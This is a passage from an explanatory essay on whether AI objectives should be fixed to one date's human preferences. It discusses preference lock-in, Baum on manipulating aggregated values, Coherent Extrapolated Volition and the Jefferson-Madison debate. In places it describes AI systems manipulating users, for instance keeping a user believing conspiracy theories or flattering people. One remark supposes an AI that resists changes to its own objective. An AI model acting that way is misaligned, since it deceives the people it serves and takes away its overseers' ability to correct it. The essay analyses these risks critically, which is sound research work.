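Another example suggests why a general formula is so hard to find. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out. When tired, she gives 10 points to inaction and −100 to a nudge. Once she has energy, she gives −100 to inaction and 100 to a nudge, even for times when she would be tired again. Bob's numbers are exactly the same, so a rule that uses only the numbers must treat both alike, but many people would want the AI to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

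One could reply that the model leaves out important differences between the two cases, such as whether the AI tells the truth. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description might help, but doubt that designers could record everything relevant in every situation. They also point out that nudging Diana may be paternalistic, since she might have good reasons for wanting to be left on the couch.

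### Why retraining may not undo lock-in

Designers could take a new snapshot every year and retrain the AI on it. This helps if people come to regret what the AI has done to them. An AI that always used Derek's latest view would stop encouraging him once he disliked being a poet, though it would start again if he began to miss it.

Bob the believer has no such regrets. The AI has shown him conspiracy theories all year because the last record favoured them, so he still believes them when the designers ask again. The new record matches the old one, and retraining therefore makes no difference.

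Bob might lose his belief by chance, but in the model the AI needs only one step to restore it. If a step is a day and the designers survey him once a year, they will record ordinary Bob only if he loses his belief just before the survey. More frequent surveys would make that more likely, but most would still find a satisfied believer.

The designers therefore can't tell from Bob's satisfaction whether the AI has locked in his view. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose user initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot working from a snapshot of the user's preferences may encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. To detect this, the designers would have to compare the user with a control group of similar people who hadn't used the chatbot, as in experiments on persuasion. This comparison isn't possible if one AI influences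 everybody.

### Influence before the fixing date

People who expect a one-time record also have a reason to influence it in advance. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys how someone could bias an AI that follows society's combined values. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that alters those values so that the result suits the person who took it. It can affect standing, measurement or aggregation, and with only Ann and Ben to count, any of these could turn Use into Keep:

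- Standing: somebody excludes Ann from the count, or kills her. Ben's scores then favour Keep by 8 to 6.
- Measurement: somebody asks Ann loaded questions or changes what she wants, so that her lead for Use falls from 6 points to less than 2.
- Aggregation: somebody gives Ben more than three times Ann's weight.

Designers can do some of this without breaking any rule. They might count everyone alive or only people who meet some moral standard, and might weigh people equally or by how strongly they feel. Baum considers many such choices defensible, so designers can work out which one favours their own wishes and then justify it on principle. They can also choose the date on which preferences are fixed to suit themselves. If they expect Ann to change her mind next year, they can get Use by recording her preferences now or Keep by waiting, and either record would be accurate.

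A biased count can also make its result look legitimate. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which Baum directs, illustrates its summary of the paper with a ballot from the sham 1938 referendum on Nazi Germany's annexation of Austria. The circle for "yes" is larger than the one for "no".

Baum also imagines a country that invests in AI while its rival invests in weapons. The first country builds a powerful AI that follows the values of everyone currently alive. The rival then kills the first country's entire population, and the AI follows the values of the survivors. The rival's strategy works only if the AI counts people after the attack. If the first country had already fixed a snapshot objective, the AI would go on serving the preferences of the people who were killed.

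A fixed date therefore removes one reason for violence after that date but strengthens the reason for violence before it. If preferences were counted regularly, a group that biased one count might lose its advantage at the next. With a single count, the group would keep its advantage for as long as the AI runs, and its rivals would have less chance to correct the result.

Past violence also affects whose preferences are counted. Baum argues that without genocide, Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of the population of the Americas, though imported diseases make the size of the difference hard to estimate. He adds that Indigenous peoples tend to value nonhumans and future generations more than other populations do. An AI that counts everyone alive today would then give less weight to people like Cara and Dev partly because of those killings. Governments have also used fertility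 policies and forced sterilization to change the make-up of their populations. If AI systems themselves had standing, somebody could sway the count by copying software.

AI systems could bias a snapshot even if nobody intended it. Suppose a recommender turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist because his clicks make the effort worthwhile from the third step. The designers of a more powerful AI then record his preferences, and their system keeps him a believer. The recommender's influence may have been temporary, like most of the attitude change in the persuasion experiments, but a snapshot AI would keep renewing it.

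### Which influence is legitimate?

Everyone's preferences have been influenced by other people, so designers can't solve this by excluding the ones that have. Baum defines manipulation broadly enough to include ethics teaching and democratic debate, and he approves of both. He also suggests that the women's suffrage movement was a good manipulation, since it corrected who had standing. He objects to disinformation and forced assimilation because they favour people with money, political control and few scruples over people with better arguments.

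The designers can't judge the AI's influence by society's combined values, because the influence has altered those values. Baum shows that a rule about standing gives little help. If all living adults have standing, killing some of them doesn't break the rule, because the dead no longer qualify. We have to condemn the killing on other grounds, such as the law or an ethical theory. So designers who hoped a snapshot would spare them from imposing their own ethics still need some ethics to decide which preferences they can trust.

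Nora Ammann, whose work Carroll and colleagues cite on this difficulty, calls it the problem of legitimate value change. ParetoUD is an attempt to sidestep it by allowing only influence that every version of the person would accept. Kanwal and Tran instead propose limits on how an AI may change people. Their model keeps track of a person's beliefs separately from their preferences. It also separates the AI's actions from the way designers have it present information and frame choices. The AI tries to improve the person's well-being within five limits:

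- Inner coherence: it must not create too much conflict between the person's immediate wants, goals, commitments and values.
- Reflective endorsement: looking back at the end, the person must not strongly prefer some other course that was readily available.
- Bounded influence: it must not move the person's preferences too far or too fast from where they would have been under a baseline policy.
- Epistemic integrity: it must not be expected to increase the factual errors on which the person's preferences depend.
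- Empowerment: when it is unsure what the person wants, it should favour keeping their options open.

The limit on factual errors can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy theories are likely to make Bob's beliefs less accurate, whereas a nudge to exercise needn't mislead Diana. This improves on objectives that use only the scores. But an AI could still steer Ann by telling her only the facts that favour Use. In the persuasion experiments, true claims worked about as well as false ones, so a ban on falsehoods might not make an AI much less persuasive.

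Reflective endorsement would probably stop an AI from making Derek a poet, because he would regret it. It wouldn't protect Bob, who approves of his conversion once he is a believer. Like the final-reward objective, it relies on the judgment of the person the AI has changed.

Bounded influence might protect Bob, but its formula restricts a slight lasting change more than a strong temporary one. Kanwal and Tran measure how far the person's preferences are from the baseline at each moment, add up those distances, and cap the total. Suppose we measure Ann's preferences by how many points she favors Use over Keep. An AI that moves her by 1 point for forty years adds 40 to the total. One that moves her from favoring Keep by 6 points to favoring Use by 6, but only for a year, adds 12. Yet a strong temporary push just before the fixing date would bias a snapshot most.

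They add a second cap, which they describe as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the person's distance from the baseline at any one moment. A low enough cap would prevent the 12-point push. It would also prevent an AI from helping Ann make any large and lasting change, even one she had good reasons to want.

Another objection concerns the baseline for judging an AI's influence. Kanwal and Tran suggest comparing an AI that teaches with a human tutor rather than with no teaching, and admit that a baseline of no intervention is unsuitable where people's existing preferences reflect discrimination or addiction. Baum mentions people who have adapted to poverty by wanting less. A strict limit on influence would protect those lowered expectations as if people had chosen them freely.

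Kanwal and Tran don't specify the baseline, the distance measures or the size of each limit, and they say that choosing them involves moral commitments. Their proposal is therefore closer to a list of decisions for designers than to a test of legitimacy. But it draws attention to how people came to hold their views, which the scores in Bob's and Diana's cases can't show.

Perhaps designers should ask people which kinds of influence they accept. Ann might welcome arguments and accurate information but refuse flattery, and an AI that respected this would leave her free to change her mind. Her answer would carry less weight if she had already spent years with an AI that flattered her. If the designers first asked Bob after he had become a believer, he might well approve of the methods that had converted him.

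## Would counting idealized preferences solve the problem?

Bob the believer might approve of the methods that converted him, but he would probably stop approving if he learned that the conspiracy theories were false. Designers could therefore set aside what Bob says he wants and work out what he would want if he knew the facts. *Why We Need to Idealize Ethics* (2006) gives a reason to do something like this. If approving of an act were enough to make it right for you, you could never be mistaken about whether it was right, and thinking harder would be pointless. A snapshot similarly treats Ann's answers on the fixing date as beyond correction.

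*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) is the best-known proposal for an AI that acts on idealized preferences. Yudkowsky worried that the programmers of a superintelligence might hold values that later generations would find appalling.

### How the extrapolation works

Yudkowsky's running example is Fred, who has to choose between two boxes. One contains a diamond. Fred guesses that it is in box A and asks for that one, but it is in box B. There is a sense in which Fred wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this his volition. To find it, an AI would start from a detailed model of Fred's mind and extrapolate, or work out how his wishes would change under four improvements:

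- Knowing more: Fred learns where the diamond is and asks for box B.
- Thinking faster: someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, find a way to do it with three ropes and a teddy bear.
- Being more the person he wishes he were: Fred wants to kill Steve, supposedly to protect others. In fact he hates Steve, and he also believes that hatred never justifies killing. With less hatred he would be horrified by the plan, so his volition doesn't include it.
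- Growing up further together: people form their views in company, so the model includes how they would influence one another.

The AI also needs to know how far to trust the result. Yudkowsky proposes three rough measures. Spread is unpredictability, as when there is a 30 percent chance you will want a banana tomorrow. Muddle is self-contradiction, as when you would refuse the banana if you got it and complain if you didn't. Ann would be muddled if she came to prefer whichever policy the AI didn't follow. Distance is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as she is now. Fred would accept box B at once, but he might need years of education to accept some of his other extrapolated wishes, and a few might never make sense to him.

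The AI then acts only where many people's extrapolated wishes agree, which is what "coherent" means in the name. Coherence depends on how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 percent.

Warnings also need less agreement than positive directions. Suppose our distant future selves will probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this would be a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have, but not to fill people's lives with cheesecake today. Where humanity's course depends on decisions that people haven't made yet, the AI should leave the options open and wait.

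Both rules seem to favour Keep, because people can still spend a stock that the AI has preserved but can't restore one that it has spent. Ann could object that waiting is also bad for her and Ben, who go without in the meantime, and that her own "no" to Keep ought to count as a warning. Yudkowsky's answer would depend on how narrow a range of futures the AI rules out, which is hard to measure when there are only two policies.

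### A starting point that may replace itself

Yudkowsky assumed that the programmers would make mistakes, so he designed CEV as an "initial dynamic", a starting procedure meant mainly to determine what procedure people would want to replace it with. The replacement might be a better way of extrapolating, a constitution, or no AI at all.

For the same reason, he rejected giving each person their own extrapolated wish. A collective procedure could create such a world if people decided together that they wanted it. But if the programmers began with separate individual wishes, nobody could later change the rules for how those wishes interact.

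Yudkowsky's views changed while he was writing the essay. Within two days he declared it "already obsolete", and he left the older passages in to show that he was still working things out. He now thought the rules about how much agreement the AI needs, which give extra weight to warnings, suited a pleasant world to live in better than a starting procedure. If replacing the first design took very wide agreement, people might never escape the programmers' mistakes. He added that in 2005 he might scrap CEV altogether.

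Yudkowsky's later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, still describes an AI that does what "currently existing humans" would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and understood and controlled themselves better. The AI does this only to the extent that most of them would want the same things. Yudkowsky also warns that CEV is far too difficult a goal for a first advanced AI.

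CEV is only partly a snapshot. Its extrapolation base, the set of people whose minds the procedure starts from, comes from a single date. The objective can change, but only if those people's extrapolated wishes call for it.

### What idealization does for each gap

Idealization works best on changes of mind that come from learning something. Suppose Ann scores Use at 10 because she thinks the resource will renew itself. Years later she learns that it won't, and changes her scores to 3 for Use and 9 for Keep. An AI that extrapolates early Ann's preferences with the facts supplied gets 3 and 9 too. As Yudkowsky puts it, "if we predictably scream later, the rules change now," so the AI follows Keep without waiting for Ann to discover her mistake.

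Other changes are harder to anticipate. Parfit stopped wanting to be a poet without learning anything that counted against poetry. If Ann's preferences change in the same way, early Ann isn't missing any fact or argument, so the AI would have to model how she changes over the years, which depends partly on what the AI does. Yudkowsky recognized this difficulty in 2004 and wrote that he was still working out how to keep the prediction from referring back to itself forever.

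The Arbital page rejects the simpler plan of asking what people will think in a thousand years. The AI would influence the answer, and even without the AI, people might accidentally alter their brains by then to feel nothing but bliss. Yudkowsky instead proposes counting only changes in preferences that have the right kind of cause, such as learning facts, considering more arguments or understanding oneself better.

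That restriction is also supposed to filter out manipulation, and in Bob's case it probably would, because his preferences depend on false beliefs. Self-knowledge can help when nobody has lied. *On the limits of idealized values* (Carlsmith, 2021) gives the example of Betty, who is passionate about a cause but would drop it if she knew she was really trying to impress a friend. Ann might likewise drop her support for Use if she learned a chatbot had flattered her into it.

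But if an AI has changed what Ann cares about and she is glad of it, learning the cause may not undo the change. Knowing that a teacher gave you a love of music is no reason to give it up. The result can also depend on when the procedure consults the person. Yudkowsky would have the AI ask whether Fred wants a desire included before extrapolating Fred's volition. If the AI asks Bob this before he has learned the facts, he will vote to keep his beliefs.

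Idealization does least for Cara and Dev, because they aren't in the extrapolation base. Yudkowsky wrote in 2004 that the trillions or more people who might live later could matter far more than the six billion then alive. But he thought that later values would grow from those of the living, and that the living had the right to make at least some of the key decisions.

The Arbital page defends the same boundary against proposals to add other mammals, aliens or the dead. If these beings ought to count, the extrapolated wishes of the living can add them, whereas including them from the start might build in a mistake. Yudkowsky admits that this argument would also justify extrapolating only the people who built the AI and trusting them to care about everyone else. He therefore relies on the political argument that "everyone now alive" is a simple boundary people could agree on without a fight,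 and that the dead can't object to it.

Cara and Dev can't complain either, so this argument leaves them out too. But the page defends including small children and isolated tribes partly because they will be present in the future the AI shapes, and so will Cara and Dev. An unsigned comment on the page makes a related point by listing rival claims. A woman with many children wants weight for future generations, a rich woman wants weight in proportion to present influence, and an old-fashioned man wants to count everyone who has ever lived. The commenter doubts that any of these proposals, or equal weight for the living, stands out enough to settle the dispute.

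Reflection might raise Ann's and Ben's concern for Cara and Dev above the one-seventh at which Keep wins, but the procedure doesn't guarantee this.

In Yudkowsky's own worst case, most of humanity turns out to be selfish even after extrapolation, and wants a rule that lets anyone with enough computing power create conscious beings and torture them. The rule passes because it harms none of the voters, apart from offending the minority who care about fairness. The victims have no vote because they don't exist yet.

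The Arbital page suggests a safeguard in which the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors could veto the result for humanity as a whole. After a veto, the AI would run the procedure again without the extrapolated minds that would ignore everyone else's welfare if they had the power. This might well protect the tortured beings, but it would do so by adding a second group of living people who care about them.

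The living might also use CEV to bind their descendants. Yudkowsky guessed that CEV's successor would include a bill of rights, perhaps one that no later generation could repeal.

### Running the procedure from two dates

The Arbital page suggests that if the ancient Greeks had built a superintelligence and given it their values, they would have told it to maximize glorious deaths in battle. Yudkowsky asks what they should have done instead, if they were wise enough to notice that people change their minds. In 2004 he had asked what you would advise terrorist programmers, whose values you detest, if they sincerely wanted to avoid a terrible mistake. He answered that you couldn't persuade them to adopt your values, but you might persuade them to distrust their own, extrapolate from them, and include the whole world in the extrapolation. He thought he should follow the same advice.

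We can turn the example of the Greeks into a test. Let $E(t)$ be the result of running one idealizing procedure on the people alive at date $t$, starting from their minds as they are on that date. Now compare two dates, such as 400 BC and 2026:

$$E(400\ \text{BC}) \stackrel{?}{=} E(2026)$$

If idealizing people's preferences from different dates gives the same result, the choice between those dates doesn't matter. If the results differ, somebody still has to choose which date's preferences to idealize.

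We would need to test an idealization procedure separately on each gap, because it could work for Bob, whose error is factual, and still fail for Ann. To test it on changing preferences, we would run it on early Ann and on later Ann and compare the results. For the unborn, we would run it on Ann and Ben and then on a later population that includes Cara and Dev. For manipulation, we would run it on Bob before and after his conversion.

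A procedure can pass this test and still be useless. Yudkowsky imagines one that replaces Fred with a potted plant and reads his wishes from the movement of its leaves. It might give the same result for a Greek, but the result would have nothing to do with either of them. A procedure that turned everybody into the same kind of addict would also pass. Agreement between the results counts only if it comes about because the people at both dates would be responding to good reasons.

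Nobody can run the full test, because the Greeks' minds are gone and no one can yet extrapolate a mind. If the Greeks could have seen the result in advance, they might have been horrified to find no glorious deaths in it and overruled the procedure. Yudkowsky imagines Americans in 1800 looking at the year 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would have recoiled from interracial marriage, and some might have wondered whether ending slavery was a good idea if it led there. He considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the outcome and answer only yes or no. This might catch a disastrous error in the program, but the judge's values would also come from the time when the objective was fixed.

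CEV's coherence requirement doesn't replace the test, because it concerns agreement among people alive at the same time. Extrapolated Greeks might agree with one another almost unanimously, and so might extrapolated people of today, but the two groups might still want different things. Comparing people alive now who start from very different cultures would give some indirect evidence. If the procedure brought them all to the same conclusion, it would be more likely to bring the Greeks there too. That evidence would be limited, though, because people alive now share a century and many use the same few AI systems.

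### Would reflection bring people to the same conclusions?

Yudkowsky gives several reasons for expecting agreement. People often disagree because their factual beliefs differ, some of them reason badly, or they act on impulses they wish they didn't have, and the extrapolation is meant to correct all of these. He adds that kind wishes reinforce one another, while hostile ones tend to cancel out. Catholics in Belfast who hated Protestants wanted roughly the opposite of what Protestants who hated Catholics wanted, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King could both wish everybody well.

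CEV also doesn't need people to agree about everything. According to the Arbital page, nearly everyone would still object to being turned into paperclips however much they learned, but people don't need to agree on pizza toppings. An AI could act only on the shared preference. It also wouldn't have to predict what each individual would want. Yudkowsky imagines it concluding, with 99 percent confidence, that between 78 and 82 percent of people would support some proposal.

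The case against convergence starts from the fact that agents can differ in what they want for its own sake. Carlsmith considers "idealizing subjectivism", the view that something is valuable for a person because an idealized version of that person would value it. He accepts that, on this view, there could be perfectly consistent agents who want as much suffering as possible, or who don't care about their own future agony. These agents would be making no mistake by their own standards, and more facts wouldn't change their minds. Real people are less strange, but they may still differ in how much they value freedom, tradition or the natural world even when they agree on all the facts.

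Careful thought can also create disagreement. Baum points to the philosopher David Benatar, who holds that causing someone to exist can harm them but cannot benefit them, and concludes that nobody should have children. Humanity would then die out. Benatar presumably didn't want this before he studied the question, and few people who haven't studied it want it. Baum says it is an empirical question whether such cases are rare, and that it may not have an answer yet.

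Yudkowsky doubts that everyone would arrive at the same moral theory after reflection. The Arbital page calls it unlikely that all humans have the same implicit moral questions. He is therefore optimistic only about a limited set of conclusions, and the test can be limited in the same way. Idealized preferences at the two dates might both favor preventing extinction, curing diseases and stopping torture, but differ on Use and Keep. The fixing date would then matter only for Use and Keep.

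Agreement that killing people is bad would rule out many terrible futures, including the one in which the AI replaces everybody with people who are easier to please. But it would do little to settle how much of a forest to leave for Cara. Designers may most need an answer about the policies on which generations disagree.

### Does the order of reflection matter?

Even two copies of Ann might reach different conclusions from the same material. Suppose she starts undecided, but once she leans one way, she discounts any argument for the other side. The copy that hears the best argument for Keep first will favour Keep and dismiss the argument for Use, while the copy that hears them in reverse order will favour Use. Both copies have heard everything, so we can't use "full information" to decide which one to follow.

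This bias is a fault in reasoning, and thinking faster or better should reduce it. But order can matter even when the reasoning is sound. A person who grows up in one town and later visits another usually loves the first one more, and we don't consider this a mistake. Kanwal and Tran review research in which people form preferences while answering questions, so earlier questions probably influence later answers. Yudkowsky similarly wrote that after years of education, different possible versions of Fred would probably write different AIs.

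The AI could deal with this by trying many orders and measuring how much the results vary. If 98 percent of the sequences led Ann to Keep, the order would hardly matter. If 60 percent led to Keep and 40 percent to Use, the AI would treat the question as unsettled and leave both options open. This is a good reply when the AI can wait, but the percentages depend on which sequences the designers include and what is in them.

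Carlsmith imagines a novel that regularly turns its readers into egoists, though it contains no falsehoods or errors in logic. An altruist learns that it would convert him too. His idealized self will be an egoist who considers the book a revelation if he reads it, and an altruist who considers it brainwashing if he doesn't. Carlsmith discusses the suggestion that persuasion is suspect if it would have worked whatever the message was. This test would rule out a pattern of pixels that could convince you of anything, but not the novel, which works because of what it contains. The test would also count against our attachment to our families, since we would have loved whichever family we grew up in.

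An AI that influences people before the fixing date might still influence their idealized preferences. It could give them an early experience or loyalty that changes how they respond to everything they learn afterwards. More knowledge would remove a false belief, but it might not remove this kind of influence.

### Why should Ann listen to her ideal self?

Philosophers have debated a related idea, the full-information theory of what is good for a person. On this theory, what is good for Ann is roughly what she would want for herself if she fully understood the lives open to her. In some versions, this better-informed Ann advises the actual Ann. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) describes the philosopher Peter Railton's version, on which something is good for Ann if her fully informed self, thinking about Ann's actual situation, would want her to want it.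 These theories concern one person's good rather than the whole future, but CEV shares some of their problems.

Idealized preferences are appealing partly because they connect a person's good to what moves her. Loeb (1995), in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good*, describes the problem with lacking this connection as alienation. If Ann's good need have nothing to do with her motives, it is unclear why she should take an interest in it. But an ideal adviser can become so unlike Ann that its preferences for her are no longer connected to her motives either.

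Rosati (1995) makes this objection. Norlin's (1995) review of her article explains that the adviser needs emotional capacities that the actual person may lack. To understand how a tactless man hurts his friends, his adviser must be able to empathize with them. The tactless man lacks this ability, so he may be unmoved by what his adviser wants. Norlin compares him to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving version of him would.

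Rosati also doubts that such an adviser could exist. Choosing between a life of close attention to others and a life of indifference means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life seems to require already being a certain sort of person. To appreciate both, an adviser would have to change character so completely that no settled personality would be left to compare them.

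Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, also concludes that the approach is unworkable. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's complaint that the limits idealization removes play "a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do. For example, Ann may enjoy exploring a forest partly because she doesn't know what she will find there, and an adviser who knows everything can't enjoy it in that way.

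A being with full information would need a mind far beyond any human one, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. This "galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with light bouncing between tiny machines, which compute something that galaxy Joe can't explain and that probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather have puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe tells him that this would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or has gone wrong.

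The usual replies make the adviser more like the person. Norlin observes that Rosati hasn't shown that an ideal adviser is impossible, and that her objections apply only to an adviser who must know everything, not to one who knows as much as the person herself could know. For Shemmer, what the informed self can reasonably want the person to want is limited by what that self could reliably convey to her. *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, a thesis that defends full-information theories against Rosati, treats a person's ideals about what kind of person to be as part of her present motives, so the adviser must take them into account. A commenter on the Arbital page raises another objection, attributed to Sobel, in which the adviser finds ordinary life so limited that she recommends death. The commenter would give the adviser only knowledge and skills that the person could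 have gained with enough time, so that the adviser sees the person as misinformed rather than hopeless.

These replies are convincing within limits, but they make the two-date test harder to pass. The less the procedure changes Ann, the more reason she has to accept its conclusions, but the more those conclusions depend on what she was like when it began. Ancient Greeks who learned only what they could readily absorb might well go on wanting glory in battle. A procedure that changed them enough that they reached our conclusions might produce advisers no Greek would have recognised. Yudkowsky's measure of distance has the same drawback, because a longer distance gives the AI more chance of escaping the errors of its time but takes it further from what people accept.

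Yudkowsky partly avoids the objection by denying that CEV has any moral authority. He wouldn't have to change his mind to match its conclusions, and he thinks people should develop their own philosophies instead of asking an AI what they would ideally believe. He also thinks someone helping a friend should stop extrapolating once the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees. He makes an exception for a powerful AI, because granting Fred a wish that kills him wouldn't be kind. But if the AI acts in Ann's name against her stated wishes, she may reasonably want an explanation, and "your ideal self would agree" explains little if she has no reason to trust that self.

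### Who chooses the ideal conditions?

Somebody also has to decide what counts as ideal. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks what could justify that decision if people's responses are what make things valuable. We keep a watch's battery charged because a weak one may make the watch show the wrong time. That reason assumes that the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong, and we wouldn't have that reason to charge the battery. Similarly, someone who thinks Ann's attitudes create value can't say that we idealize them to make them more accurate about value.

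Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies on behalf of views that count idealized preferences. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't know that they are incompatible and would be miserable together, so the marriage would not benefit her. She seems to be responding to a marriage she has wrongly imagined, and informing her would let her respond to the real one. Enoch continued the argument in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*. Sobel's example leaves room for his objection, because it justifies correcting false beliefs about an option but not making a person calmer, kinder or more consistent.

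CEV involves changes of both kinds. Carlsmith considers three ways to choose among idealizing procedures and finds problems with each. Designers could look for a procedure that is best regardless of what people think, but the facts don't determine whether Ann should reflect in a calm mood or a passionate one. They could use the procedure that Ann favours now, but she may be wrong about that too, and her present opinion would then be the one thing nobody could correct. Or they could use the procedure that ideal Ann would favour, but they can't identify ideal Ann until they have chosen a procedure.

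Designers would also have to decide whether people should reflect together or alone. Yudkowsky wants them to reflect together because he expects company to make them nicer. Baum replies that people in groups also conform and favour fellow members, and that much of the best moral philosophy came from people working largely alone. Designers would also need to choose how long the reflection should last and what to do with any contradictions that remain.

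Yudkowsky accepts that these choices could have an enormous effect, and his remedy is to let the starting procedure improve itself. He recognises that you need some definition of "wiser" before you can ask what definition you would choose if you were wiser. You can start by asking what definition you would choose if you knew more, then ask the person who results, and continue until the answers stop changing.

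Different procedures for idealizing preferences may stop in different places. Suppose some designers begin with solitary reflection, and the people it produces conclude that solitary reflection is best. Other designers begin with group reflection, and the people it produces prefer group reflection. Both procedures are stable. Yudkowsky allows for this possibility and says he could live with any of the endpoints as long as the resulting world was a good place to live. That attitude is reasonable if all the endpoints are good, but it is harder to share if only some of them leave Cara a forest.

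The Arbital page offers a more modest defence, that people who disagree about an answer can still agree on a method. Its example is two physicists who give different values for the mass of an electron. Neither would let an AI adopt the other's figure, and a figure halfway between would satisfy neither, but both might accept an AI that weighed the evidence properly. The comparison helps explain why rivals might agree to CEV before they know what it will recommend. It gives less reason to trust the result, because the electron has a mass whatever method the physicists use. If Enoch is right, people who think that our responses create value can't say that an idealizing procedure is likewise looking for an answer that exists independently of the procedure.

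The rule for combining people's idealized wishes is another choice that designers can get wrong. The Arbital page had favoured something like Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model, in which representatives of different views bargain with one another. In Bostrom's original version, bargaining starts from what would happen if a random participant became dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed a flaw, which Yudkowsky described in a note added in 2023. Suppose 1 percent of people really want to create hell for everyone else, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. If every other dictator would bring about heaven, with a value of 1, the starting point is worth this much to an ordinary person:

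$$0.99 \times 1 - 0.01 \times 100 = -0.01$$

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the other 99 percent would gain by handing over the entire future in return for a promise not to harm them. Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who couldn't reliably spot this problem wasn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that this might include him. If designers had already given an AI that rule and lost the power to change it, the discovery would have come too late.

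## Can the objective be left open to revision?

Yudkowsky could still correct the flaw that Cederborg found, because nobody had built an AI that relied on the rule. Designers might try to keep the ability to make corrections once an AI is running, by setting a procedure for changing its objective instead of a final objective. Ann and Ben could then choose Use today, and Cara and Dev could change the AI's objective when they grow up.

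### Jefferson and Madison on binding later generations

Thomas Jefferson and James Madison argued over the same choice soon after the US Constitution came into force. In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (6 September 1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought not, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it yields without owning it outright. If a man could bind his successors to pay his debts, he could consume several generations' worth of the land's yield, and the land would then belong to the dead. Jefferson imagined Louis XV's generation borrowing from Genoa to "eat, drink, and be merry", with no interest for 19 years and 12.5 percent a year forever after. He thought the next generation would owe the lenders nothing.

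Jefferson took the figure of 19 years from a table of deaths. In a society where 23,994 people are born each year and die at the ages in the table, 348,417 people are over 21 at any time. Half of them will be dead in 18 years and 8 months. After 19 years, most of the adults who agreed to a law are dead, so Jefferson concluded that every law and constitution naturally expires then. The interval depends on how long people live, and would be about 30 years if everyone reached 80 and births were steady.

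Jefferson denied that the power to repeal laws leaves later generations as free as they would be if laws expired. He argued that the people can't all assemble, their representatives don't represent them equally, and factions and bribery get in the way. These obstacles can keep a permanent law in force, whereas a law that expires needs fresh support to continue.

Madison replied to Jefferson on 4 February 1790 that a constitution revised so often would lose the respect that comes with age, and that each revision would give factions something to fight over (*The Madison-Jefferson Exchange on the Ratification and the Bill of Rights*). He added that a failed renewal might leave no government at all. If ordinary laws expired too, most property rights would expire with them, and people would have less reason to work steadily for the future.

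Madison also argued that the living can claim the earth only in its natural state. The dead improved it, and people who benefit from the improvements owe something for them. Some debts also serve people not yet born, such as those taken on to repel an invasion whose effects would have lasted for generations. Madison's test was that the living must not owe more than the dead passed on to them.

Madison's last objection concerned majority rule, which Jefferson had taken for granted. Madison held that a majority may bind a minority only because the society has agreed to majority rule, and that in strict theory every member must have agreed. People born later never agreed, so unless their silence counts as "tacit assent", they would have to accept the rule expressly or re-enact every law unanimously. Madison still liked Jefferson's principle as a curb on unjust burdens, and said he would be glad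 to see the United States announce it.

### What carries over to an AI

Jefferson's argument about repeal applies even more strongly to an AI. A law doesn't resist its own repeal, but Ann and Ben's AI had a reason to block anyone who tried to change its objective. With an expiry date, people who want Keep wouldn't have to win a campaign against a powerful opponent. But an AI that maximizes the current total might hurry to spend the stock before that date, or try to stop the objective from expiring.

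His claim about usufruct could rule out the option Use, regardless of what Ann and Ben prefer. Someone with the usufruct of an orchard may eat the fruit but not sell the trees for timber. If Ann and Ben's resource is a forest, they may take only what grows back. If it is a mineral, which doesn't grow back, there is no yield to take, and they can't work out from the principle how much they may use.

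Madison's argument about inheritance could justify some of the burdens that an AI's objective places on later people. If Use paid for a defence against asteroids, for example, Cara might owe something for her safety. But she scores Use at 1 and Keep at 8, so by Madison's test Ann and Ben have burdened her more than they have benefited her. Even if she does owe something, she can meet that obligation without keeping their whole objective for ever.

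His worry about a failed renewal is harder to answer. People need to know what a powerful AI will do if its objective expires while they are still arguing about the next one. Designers could have it maintain essential services and avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. But those instructions amount to Keep, so Ben could get the policy he prefers just by refusing to agree.

When people have depended for years on an AI that influences them, their silence is weak evidence of tacit assent to its objective, because that influence may be why they don't object.

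### Five ways to keep an objective open

Designers could leave room for change in several ways:

| Design | Who may revise | What stays fixed | How people born later gain a voice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow present preferences | Everyone alive, by changing their minds | The method for reading and combining preferences | The AI counts them once they have preferences |
| Renew on a schedule | The voters at each renewal | The dates, the voting rule and what happens if a vote fails | They vote once they are old enough |
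| Start with a narrow objective | The people who assign tasks | The limits on the AI's tasks | Through whatever institutions control those people |
| Reflect for a long time first | Everyone who takes part in the debate | A ban on irreversible steps until the debate ends | They join the debate |
| Take turns | Nobody, in the basic version | The list of people and the scoring rule | They have none unless designers extend the list |

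The first design is also called dynamic alignment. A dynamically aligned AI pursues whatever people want at the time, whereas a statically aligned one, such as an AI with a snapshot objective, keeps pursuing the particular things people wanted when its developers trained it. An order to protect the prime minister can be read in the same two ways. After an election, a bodyguard could keep protecting the person who held the office when he received the order, or switch to the new prime minister.

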